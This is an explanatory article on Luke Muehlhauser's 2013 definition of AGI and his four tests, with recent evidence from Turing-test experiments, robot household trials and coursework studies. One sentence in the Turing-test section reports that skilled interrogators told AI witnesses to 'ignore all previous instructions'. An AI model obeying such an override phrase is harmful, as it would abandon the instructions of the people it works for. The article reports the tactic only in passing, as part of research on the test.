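# Luke Muehlhauser's "What is AGI?" (2013) and its four tests for artificial general intelligence

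## What did the 2013 post say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can solve many kinds of problem in many settings. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. They usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, a system that performs well only on the tasks it was built for, such as a program that only plays chess. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on its history. Goertzel needed a title for a book and wanted to distinguish his research from work on narrow AI.

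In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser tried to define AGI in a short blog post, *What is AGI?*. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Muehlhauser led it from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He has written dozens of articles on technological forecasting, the theory of an intelligence explosion and the science of rationality, according to the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*. In May 2015 he left for a research job at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, as Krakovna announced in *MIRI's New Executive Director* (2015). He now leads grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Coefficient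 Giving, according to its page *Luke Muehlhauser*.

Muehlhauser set out to answer an objection that he said was among the most common MIRI heard: "AGI is ill-defined, so you can't really say much about it." Some experts raised it too. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI society AAAI, had declined to guess when human-level AI would arrive because he did not think the notion of human-level intelligence was meaningful. The AI scientists William Uther and Alan Bundy had given much the same answer. Muehlhauser quoted all three in a companion post of June 2013, *What is Intelligence?* He also explained there that he used "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but had come to favor "AGI" because many AI researchers disliked the term "human-level" but accepted the contrast between narrow and general.

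Muehlhauser granted that the term "AGI" was imprecise but argued that people could still discuss it, since engineers had made good progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on a definition of one. He also admitted that a term carrying no information would be useless, so he offered a rough definition of intelligence in June and four possible operational definitions of AGI in August. An operational definition specifies an observable result that would count as having the thing defined.

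### Intelligence as efficient optimization

The June definition starts from work by Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists. All ten concerned an individual dealing with an outside environment. They also implied that the individual has a goal, since success requires one. Their emphasis on learning and adapting implied that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

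They then turned the sentence into an equation. For an agent π, universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, but every environment counts. Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they wanted a definition and regarded a practical test as a separate project.

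Muehlhauser used the sentence but not the equation. He called the ability it describes "optimization power", an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences. He then compared two agents with equal optimization power, one of which needs far more resources than the other. The agent that needs fewer resources seems more intelligent, so he proposed defining intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. The idea came from *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (October 2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and the title became MIRI's name for its working definition.

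Suppose agents A and B attempt the same twenty unrelated tasks and each completes fifteen, but A uses 10 units of computing time and B uses 1,000. Both have an optimization power of 15. Dividing by computing time gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.015, so A counts as a hundred times as intelligent, the kind of result Muehlhauser wanted. But if B instead uses one unit of computing time and completes only three tasks, it scores 3, twice A's score. Taken as a literal quotient, the definition can therefore rank an agent that fails most tasks above one that completes most of them, if the first uses little enough computing time. Muehlhauser did call the definition "still pretty vague". In a footnote he suggested that a more exact version might average over a standard set of goals and environments and subtract something for resource use, which need not have this effect.

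Legg and Hutter, whose definition Muehlhauser was amending, had already considered such amendments and called them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limited computing power is an inescapable part of reality, every agent faces it anyway and the definition need not mention it. If someone instead discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they used a lot of computing power. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, and said nobody would think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They thought efficiency was well worth pursuing, but as a property separate from intelligence.

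The rat is a good counterexample, and Muehlhauser did not reply to it. But the dispute hardly matters for the August post, because none of his four tests, as he stated them, limits how much the machine may cost to run.

Like Legg and Hutter, Muehlhauser judged intelligence by performance and ignored how the machine achieved it, whether through consciousness, brute-force calculation or anything else. He reasoned that people mostly want to know whether an AI will perform well enough to replace human workers or to improve its own abilities without human help, and neither depends on a particular internal feature. He thought people might also care about machine consciousness, but there is already a separate word for that. Judging by performance also puts very different agents on one scale, from insects and thermostats to Einstein.

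Some philosophers, including Ned Block and John Searle, have rejected this approach, arguing that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent, for instance by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter observed that this objection, if valid, applies to most intelligence tests, because most measure only behaviour. It would apply equally to all four of Muehlhauser's tests.

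### The Kludge AI

After defining intelligence, Muehlhauser explained the "general" part by describing a machine that would lack it. Computers in 2013 were far better than people at some tasks, about as good at others and worse at the rest. He imagined a team joining many of the best narrow programs into one system, which he called a "Kludge AI", after engineers' slang for a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Muehlhauser thought Google might be attempting to build such a system. Google's head of research, Alfred Spector, had told an interviewer that the company's store of facts, language parsing and neural networks would become intelligent when combined and given constant feedback from users.

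Most people, like the machine, are poor or average at most tasks and far above average at only a few, so uneven ability cannot be the reason the machine doesn't qualify as AGI.

The second resemblance is in how abilities correlate. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and they call the common factor behind these correlations g, for general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected a Kludge AI to show something similar, because much more hardware could improve its performance in many of its narrow domains at once. If a researcher compared copies running the same software on different amounts of hardware, the copies good at one task would be good at the others too. Muehlhauser warned against pushing the analogy far, since people with higher IQs do not have much larger brains, but it still shows that correlated abilities do not prove general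 intelligence either.

Muehlhauser argued that the Kludge AI "wouldn't necessarily" be able to solve "somewhat-arbitrary problems in somewhat-arbitrary environments", or to transfer what it learns in one domain to another. A bundle containing a chess program and a route planner has no component for fixing a leaking tap, and its chess and route-planning abilities would not help it acquire one. The word "somewhat", used twice in the criterion, leaves open how arbitrary a problem must be before solving it counts, and the description of the Kludge AI doesn't settle this. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea of general intelligence is hard to turn into something measurable, and offered the four tests as an attempt to do so.

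### Four tests in order of difficulty

He listed them in what he called "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty":

1. In the Turing test, for which he used the conditions of a $100,000 award called the Loebner Prize, a program has to pass for human in conversation with a panel of judges.
2. In the coffee test, a robot enters an average American house it does not know and works out how to make coffee.
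3. In the robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and gets its degree.
4. In the employment test, which comes from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, machines must have the capability to automate economically important jobs completely.

Muehlhauser meant the list of tests to be definite but the ranking to be tentative. He offered no measurements to support the ranking, and besides the bracketed "apparent", he wrote "probably" when he placed the coffee test above the Turing test and again when he placed the college test above the coffee test. The ranking still amounts to a rough prediction that machines will pass the Turing test first and the employment test last.

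The tests also differ in breadth. The Turing test and the coffee test each require a single, varied performance, while earning a degree or doing a list of jobs requires many different ones. This difference matters for the warning that takes up the rest of his post.

### Chess and the driverless car

AI researchers had chosen poor milestones before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues described chess as the intellectual game par excellence, and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. He had defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.

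Muehlhauser returned to this period in 2016, when he studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He found an account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck of why chess had looked so promising. They wrote that the first AI researchers believed a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour. If so, a researcher could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that the existence of brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional should have made somebody doubt this.

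Machines overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but AGI did not follow. They did this largely by brute-force search, examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. That method is of little use for writing a letter or fixing a tap.

Muehlhauser noted in a footnote that Newell's group had foreseen that a machine might play excellent chess without teaching anyone anything about human thinking. They wrote that there might be a "trick", a device that would be to human thought as the wheel is to the leg: quite unlike the human method, supremely effective and perhaps very simple. They added that no such device appeared to be in sight.

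Muehlhauser's other example was Google's driverless car. Had he been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he wrote, he might well have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived, because it has to act on its own, at speed, in the complex and uncertain real world. But Google had built it using "cheats" that he might not have thought of, such as mapping the roads precisely beforehand. The New York Times' *Google's Road Map to Global Domination* (2013) also reports that before a Google car drove itself along any road, a person drove a car full of sensors down it, and that the sensors were accurate enough to measure the thickness of the painted lines.

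Muehlhauser overstated how much Google had mapped. According to the post, Google had mapped almost every road, freeway on-ramp and parking lot in the country before it built the car. A year later, MIT Technology Review reported that suitable maps covered only a few thousand of the millions of miles of road in the United States. Google had also not yet tackled large open parking lots or multilevel garages, according to a passage from the same article reproduced in *What self-driving cars still cannot do* (2014). If anything, the correction strengthens his point. A human driver can recognise a red light without a map, but the car would not know to obey a new stop light that appeared overnight. It would still slow down for any traffic or obstacle that its sensors detected.

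Both cases suggest that a special method may solve a task that people think requires general intelligence, so success at the task does not by itself show that the machine has general intelligence. They do not show that every task has such a shortcut, or that no test could ever work. The chess case is stronger evidence because Muehlhauser could quote leading scientists who had made the mistake in print. For the car, he had only a guess about what he would have believed fifty years earlier.

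Legg and Hutter had raised a similar worry in general terms. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and the definition would be worthless. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should keep the concept separate from the tests for it and keep improving the tests. An operational definition of AGI combines the concept with its tests so that people can check whether a system qualifies.

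### The employment test, for the time being

Muehlhauser closed by leaning towards Nilsson's employment test. He gave no explicit reason, but judging by the history he had just told, he may have favored it because a single trick is unlikely to cover a long and varied list of jobs. He did not discuss the difficulty that a big enough Kludge AI might hold a separate trick for every job on the list.

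Muehlhauser wrote that AGI still seemed "several decades away" and that he expected to pick a new working definition sometime in the next 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

Less than three years later, in another 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser proposed a more exact standard, again based on jobs. A machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The cost limit brought back resource use, which the June post had included but the four tests had not. His 70% confidence interval for the time until such a machine exists was about 10 to 120 years.

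## Have AI systems passed the Turing test and the college test?

Since 2025, several language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) have passed versions of the Turing test, but not the version in Muehlhauser's post. No system is known to have passed the college test, though language models can do much of the coursework.

### A prize nobody won

Muehlhauser took the conditions for his Turing test from the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. To win the grand prize, a program would have to talk freely with the judges for about 30 minutes, interpret sound and pictures, and convince half the judges that it was human. Muehlhauser explained in his post for MIRI that the organisers planned to set the exact conditions after a program had won a lesser "silver" prize of $25,000. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges in text alone, according to the International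 Herald Tribune (2001). Some forecasting questions later borrowed this standard.

No program ever won silver. Hugh Loebner, who paid for the contest, died in 2016, and the funding ended, according to the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*. By 2019 the rules required 25-minute conversations, and winning programs typically scored about 30 out of 100. Steve Worswick, who had won four times, told the BBC that the judges could usually spot the bot after a few questions.

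The last contest, held at Swansea University in September 2019, had no human competitors, and members of the public replaced the judging panel. Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won again (Swansea University, *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X*, 2019). A year later the BBC's *Robot Bores* called the prize defunct. Since the organisers never wrote the final conditions for the grand prize, nobody can now officially pass the first of Muehlhauser's tests, and later experiments can only approximate his outline of it.

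### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and must decide which is the person. Turing's criterion was that the interrogator should go wrong as often as in a version of the game where a man pretends to be a woman. Press reports often give the pass mark as fooling 30% of judges in five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

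Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who worked together at the University of California San Diego, ran the most thorough recent experiments. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two experiments with five-minute conversations, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a third with 15-minute conversations. The three experiments had nearly 500 participants in total.

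Jones and Bergen kept Turing's three players. Many other researchers use a simpler version in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen argue that this is probably easier for the machine, because the judge can compare it only with a mental picture of a person. In their test, the judge sees both witnesses on a split screen and can compare the machine directly with a real person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is the natural pass mark.

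The first experiment used 126 psychology undergraduates and the second 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. Four programs played the machine: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was included as a check, because if interrogators could not distinguish even ELIZA from a person, a score of 50% for the other programs might only mean that the interrogators were guessing.

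GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. The other set also told the model to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

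| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, both the undergraduates and the Prolific participants chose it over the real person as the human significantly more often than chance. Only the Prolific participants did the same for LLaMa; the undergraduates chose it at a rate statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The undergraduates may have judged better because they could ask each other about campus life.

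The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages. In the third experiment, 205 new people from Prolific played 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Both language models passed again, with interrogators picking GPT-5 as the human in 59.3% of games and LLaMa in 55.6%, compared with 16.8% for ELIZA.

Because the model also changed, the drop from 73% to 59% cannot isolate the effect of the extra time. The comparison is fairer for LLaMa, which used a persona and played against Prolific participants both times. Its score fell from 65% to 56%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But interrogators in the first two experiments also did better against LLaMa in longer games, so extra time may help them a little.

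### Thirty minutes, with sound and pictures

The tests of the persona-prompted models partly matched Muehlhauser's outline. The models fooled about half of the interrogators or more, and the conversation was unrestricted. But even the longest games lasted only 15 minutes, half the time in his outline, and all of them were conducted in text.

A test in Finland came closer in length. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people play three-party games in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, since there is far less Finnish than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish.

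The long games contained less conversation than their length suggests, because each participant was answering someone else's questions while judging. The average judge asked only about five questions. The 36 verdicts were also too few to rule out that judges are right about two times in three. Still, the experiment removes one doubt about the American results, which relied on a persona that Jones and Bergen wrote themselves. They concluded that models could not easily work out how to seem human on their own. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the instructions. It produced a persona much like Jones and Bergen's, with hesitations, half-finished sentences and the occasional evasive answer.

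Speech was harder, at least until recently. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was a person. Listeners judged the systems human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' logic and memory came close to human level, but their rhythm and emotional expression revealed them as machines. The listeners heard recordings, mostly under a minute long, and could not ask questions. The researchers had discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, which should have helped the systems pass. The results only run to September 2025.

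In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus said that its model Griffin-Lite had become the first to pass a "video Turing test". After a one-minute video call, 26 of 54 people, one short of half, thought they had been speaking to a person, according to 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Only 2.4% had thought so of the company's previous system. Griffin-Lite takes in live sound and pictures, as Muehlhauser's version of the test requires, but the calls lasted one minute rather than thirty, and Tavus ran the trial itself.

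Expert judges might also be harder to fool. Li and colleagues found that the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. But in text-based tests, Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made interrogators more accurate. They left testing specially recruited experts to future work.

The messages judges send may matter more than their knowledge of AI. In the five-minute games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few people tried either. In Finland, sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 separate judgements, only two of which were correct. A practised panel might do much better, though developers could respond to whatever the panel learned.

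### Does passing show intelligence?

Turing argued that if people cannot tell the machine from the person, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Jones and Bergen suggest instead that the test measures humanlikeness. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that this is increasingly the case, and that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a person's.

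The experiments support him. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human. Some people took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The effect of the persona is the best evidence that the Turing test is not a good measure of general intelligence. Telling GPT-4.5 to be shy and use slang cannot have made it better at solving problems, yet its score doubled from 36% to 73%. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, which can do almost nothing except turn a person's words back into questions.

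The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a broader objection in *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (2024), arguing that fluent conversation, like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence. On this view, relying on the Turing test repeats the mistake that Muehlhauser described. Until recently only people could hold a conversation, so it was natural to assume that anything able to do so would have people's other abilities too.

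But conversation is much less restricted than chess. An interrogator can bring up poetry, arithmetic or a quarrel with a neighbour, and can follow up on any answer that seems weak. Jones and Bergen therefore value the test as a complement to fixed sets of exam questions, which a model may have memorised. They also reject the idea that simple tricks could explain a pass in the three-party game, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

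Segersven and Henttonen likewise think that critics who dismiss fluent talk as surface mimicry underrate the competence it requires. They cite an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They think the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, not how intelligent it is in general.

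This defence is right about what an interrogator could find out, but most interrogators did not try to. Even a determined one can only set problems that fit into a typed conversation, so a machine could chat as well as anybody for half an hour and still be unable to finish a week's work. The results so far are good evidence that language models can imitate people in short written conversations, but weak evidence that they can solve many kinds of problem in many settings.

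### The robot at university

The college test requires years of work. Ben Goertzel proposed it in 2012, according to Muehlhauser's post for MIRI. To earn the degree, a system must enrol, attend classes and pass the coursework, though it could do any one of these without the other two.

Whether an AI can enrol at a university depends more on the university than on the AI. In 2025 the University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted an AI called Flynn to study digital art. Two human students had built Flynn as an art project. Its admission shows that a university was willing to take an AI as a student, but it is little evidence of what Flynn could learn, and admission does not earn credit towards a degree.

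The evidence on coursework is better. In *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Puthumanaillam and Ornik gave ChatGPT 115 pieces of assessed work from a semester-long undergraduate course in control systems (the engineering of devices such as autopilots) and made little effort to improve its answers. It scored 82.24%, a B, against a class average of 84.85%, and did worst on open-ended projects. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result probably understates what AI can now do.

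Markers may also fail to notice when AI has written exam answers. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4 on behalf of 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work. However, the exams were unsupervised, and people handled the enrolment and submitted the answers.

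In both studies, people gave the model the work. Taking classes as humans do would mean following lectures, asking questions, working with other students and remembering in the third year what the first year covered. If "robot" is meant literally, it would also mean getting to the classroom and handling laboratory equipment, which requires the physical skills in the coffee test. A fully online degree would avoid those physical tasks. Since 2025, AI agents that operate a web browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, have been able to open an online course and work through its quizzes, but they do so under the name of a human student, who gets any credit.

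No AI system is known to have enrolled, attended, passed the courses and received a degree for its own work. Such a degree would be better evidence of general ability than a short chat, because it covers a wider range of work, but weaker evidence than the same degree is for a person. Universities infer from a few exam answers that a student can do much else, and that inference rests on long experience with human students. ChatGPT earned a B in control systems but did noticeably weaker work on the open-ended projects, the part of the course most like an engineer's job.

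## Have AI systems passed the coffee test and the employment test?

No robot is known to have passed the coffee test, although by September 2026 robots could do a few other chores in homes they had never entered. The employment test is harder to judge because nobody has specified which jobs it covers or what score counts as passing. AI systems would fail it if the jobs included much physical work. In office work, they often match experts on short tasks, but this still falls short of automating a whole job.

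### From "never" to a set of rules

The coffee test began with a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who told PC World in July 2007 that no robot would ever enter a stranger's home and brew coffee there. Muehlhauser recorded the prediction in a footnote to his post for MIRI. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his Silicon Valley house, and thought it a good goal for some 15-year-old.

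AI researchers made coffee-making into a test at a workshop on AGI at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded narrow program could not. The participant who suggested it noted, in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, that the Turing test had a reputation for setting too high a bar and testing the wrong thing.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives detailed rules for the coffee test. Ben Goertzel, whose shorter version Muehlhauser quoted, was one of its twelve authors. The robot starts outside the front door, where it rings or knocks and explains itself to a householder who has no connection with the researchers. Once invited in, it finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves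 it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It should also cope if it has knocked on the wrong door, avoid walking into pets, and manage with incomplete equipment. For example, a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator does not.

Muehlhauser's version leaves out the doorbell and the conversation. The robot still has to find things in a house it does not know, work out what the buttons on the coffee machine do, and do the work itself.

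Neither version of the coffee test specifies how often the robot must succeed. As a human comparison, Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old who had spent a week watching and practising in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of houses. By that standard, making coffee once in one kitchen would not be enough.

They also argued that the test would be extremely hard to cheat. A builder could store a description of every coffee maker, but programming the arm movements for each one in every kitchen would cost far too much. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn similar household chores too. If this argument is wrong, a pass would show only that a machine can make coffee, much as the success of chess programs turned out to show only that machines can play chess.

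### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Several robots have met some of the four demands. In January 2024, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure learned to use a Keurig coffee machine from video demonstrations, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The article concludes that various systems have "substantially approached" the coffee test. But a robot that has learned from demonstrations of a machine does not have to figure out what the machine's buttons do.

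Researchers at the University of Edinburgh worked on the searching part of the coffee test with a robot arm. According to the university's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the arm takes a spoken request, looks for a mug by working out how to open unfamiliar kinds of drawers, and mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle. It can carry on if somebody moves the mug. The robot makes real coffee and has to find the mug, but it does not have to work out how to use a coffee machine, and it cannot enter an unfamiliar house on its own.

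Other developers have concentrated on robots that can work in unfamiliar houses. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controlled wheeled robots in homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, made beds and wiped up spills. The model completed 83% of the steps in its cleaning tasks, a measure that gives credit for partial success. The company said that the model "often makes mistakes", both in choosing what to do and in moving. A later model from the same company can follow instructions for multi-stage tasks with various kitchen appliances in unfamiliar settings, which is closer to what the coffee test requires.

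Figure ran a stricter trial in September 2026. Its founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there "without any new training". The robots' three chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels, so the trial did not test whether they could make coffee.

The scoring gave no partial credit. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on the trial. Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

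Adcock's phrase "without any new training" means that the robot received no additional training for the homes. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to it, but it had already learned all three chores from examples collected elsewhere. Figure had also built a separate controller for each chore from the same base model, which was trained on recordings of human behaviour, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

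This bears on the argument that nobody could cheat on the coffee test. When Figure trained the same controllers on the same chore examples but without the recordings of human behaviour, the controllers succeeded only 9% of the time. The broad training on those recordings therefore supplied most of the ability, as Adams and colleagues would have expected. But the robot still needed specific training for each chore. A company could presumably add coffee-making as a fourth chore, and the robot might then pass the test in many homes without being able to load a dishwasher.

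Making coffee also involves more kinds of work, done in sequence, than folding a towel. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of success at each of five stages: finding the kitchen, finding the supplies, working the machine, pouring and serving. If the stages are independent, it completes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To be as reliable as a ten-year-old, it would need a much higher success rate at every stage.

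### How much can a video show?

The technology writer Steve Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, advised readers to ignore demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, the makers may have arranged the room to avoid whatever is difficult for the robot, and editing can hide slowness and mistakes. Anyone can try a chatbot, but hardly anyone outside the companies can try a general-purpose household robot, so the robots are harder to judge.

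That is a good reason to give little weight to the Keurig clip. Figure's trial, about two weeks after Newman's article, addresses much of the complaint because the company counted its failures and released about four hours of video. The footage also shows how fast the robot works and how it recovers from mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the robot missing an object, changing its angle and trying again, and taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

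Newman suggested asking which abilities any demonstration shows and which it avoids. Figure's chores included soft, floppy materials, which are hard for robots to handle. They did not include hot liquids, breakable cups, or any machine whose controls the robot had to work out. The robot also did not have to find where a household keeps its supplies, which is much of the difficulty in making coffee in somebody else's kitchen.

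### A person as the robot's hands

Someone in London tried that part of the test without a robot by sending photographs from a phone to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, and carrying out its instructions.

The attempt went badly. The model first directed its helper to the living room. In the kitchen it mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a blue Thermos mug for a French press, and it never requested a view of the counter where the real kettle stood. It also mistook cocoa powder for instant coffee, but a closer photograph that it requested exposed the mistake. Later it confused the positions of the burners, and the helper eventually gave up and moved the pan. The coffee was fine once the helper had added milk and sugar, but the model had needed help at most stages. The helper thought the model's main weakness was making do with objects it had already seen instead of looking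 for better ones.

Readers who repeated the exercise had very different results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in one small flat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed six minutes, and its only notable mistake was having the tap turned on before the kettle was open. But another reader reported that two later Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, failed. One kept pointing to a button that was not the power button, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken.

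These anecdotes can't be used to rank the models, because the kitchens differed and some helpers were probably more forgiving than others. Nobody ran a comparison with a person giving the instructions. A reader who gives technical support for factory equipment said that directing someone else's hands is much harder than it looks. He had once spent 20 minutes finding out that a network cable was missing.

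The exercise is still useful because it separates planning from physical work. A person did all the walking, gripping and pouring, so any failure came from what the model saw or decided. The successes suggest that some models can already find the supplies in an unfamiliar kitchen and put the steps in order. Figure's trial gives a rough idea of how well a robot can do physical work in an unfamiliar home. To pass the coffee test, a robot would have to do the planning and the physical work together, and choose for itself where to look.

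### Nilsson's employment test

Adams and colleagues called the coffee test a special case of Nils Nilsson's employment test. Nilsson proposed his test in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably.

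Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, security guard and marriage counsellor. Nilsson's slides for *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) show that the sample came from a government-style list of more than 1,500 jobs. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate them all. He answered that people do all of those jobs, so human-level AI must mean AI that can do them too.

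The sample also includes housekeeping, and according to the Foresight Institute's article, a housekeeper's work already includes making coffee in an unfamiliar house. A robot that completes 56% of its chores is not close to replacing a housekeeper.

Later in the article, Nilsson relaxed the test. The jobs no longer had to be automated, as long as "we have the capability to automate them". One of his reasons was that many existing jobs would probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips had. A test that required a particular job to be automated might never be completed if the job disappeared first.

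Another advantage of the change is that it separates what machines can do from what customers and employers choose. AI Impacts (2014) gives the example of waiters. If a few diners insist on being served by a human, people will go on working as waiters however capable the machines become, so their employment would be weak evidence of what AI can or can't do.

But "capability" also makes the test vaguer. It could mean that one existing system can already do the job, or that engineers could build a machine for it with five years of funding. On the second reading, a separate special-purpose machine for every job would pass. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. But his test as stated does not require such a system, so a big enough Kludge AI could still pass.

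Adams and colleagues recognised the same risk in any long list of tasks, since a builder could write a narrow program for each one and add a switch to choose between them. They thought including tasks that require learning would help, because even the separate programs would then have to learn.

### A licence for every job

Muehlhauser proposed making the employment test more precise with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. The exam for truck drivers would include the written and driving tests for a US commercial licence.

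He admitted that this was a bit "unfair", since he doubted that any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he argued that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. An AGI would have a near-perfect memory, think faster and need no sleep, so it should be able to learn them all much sooner. This argument is reasonable if the machine does learn the jobs, but its exam scores would not show how it earned them.

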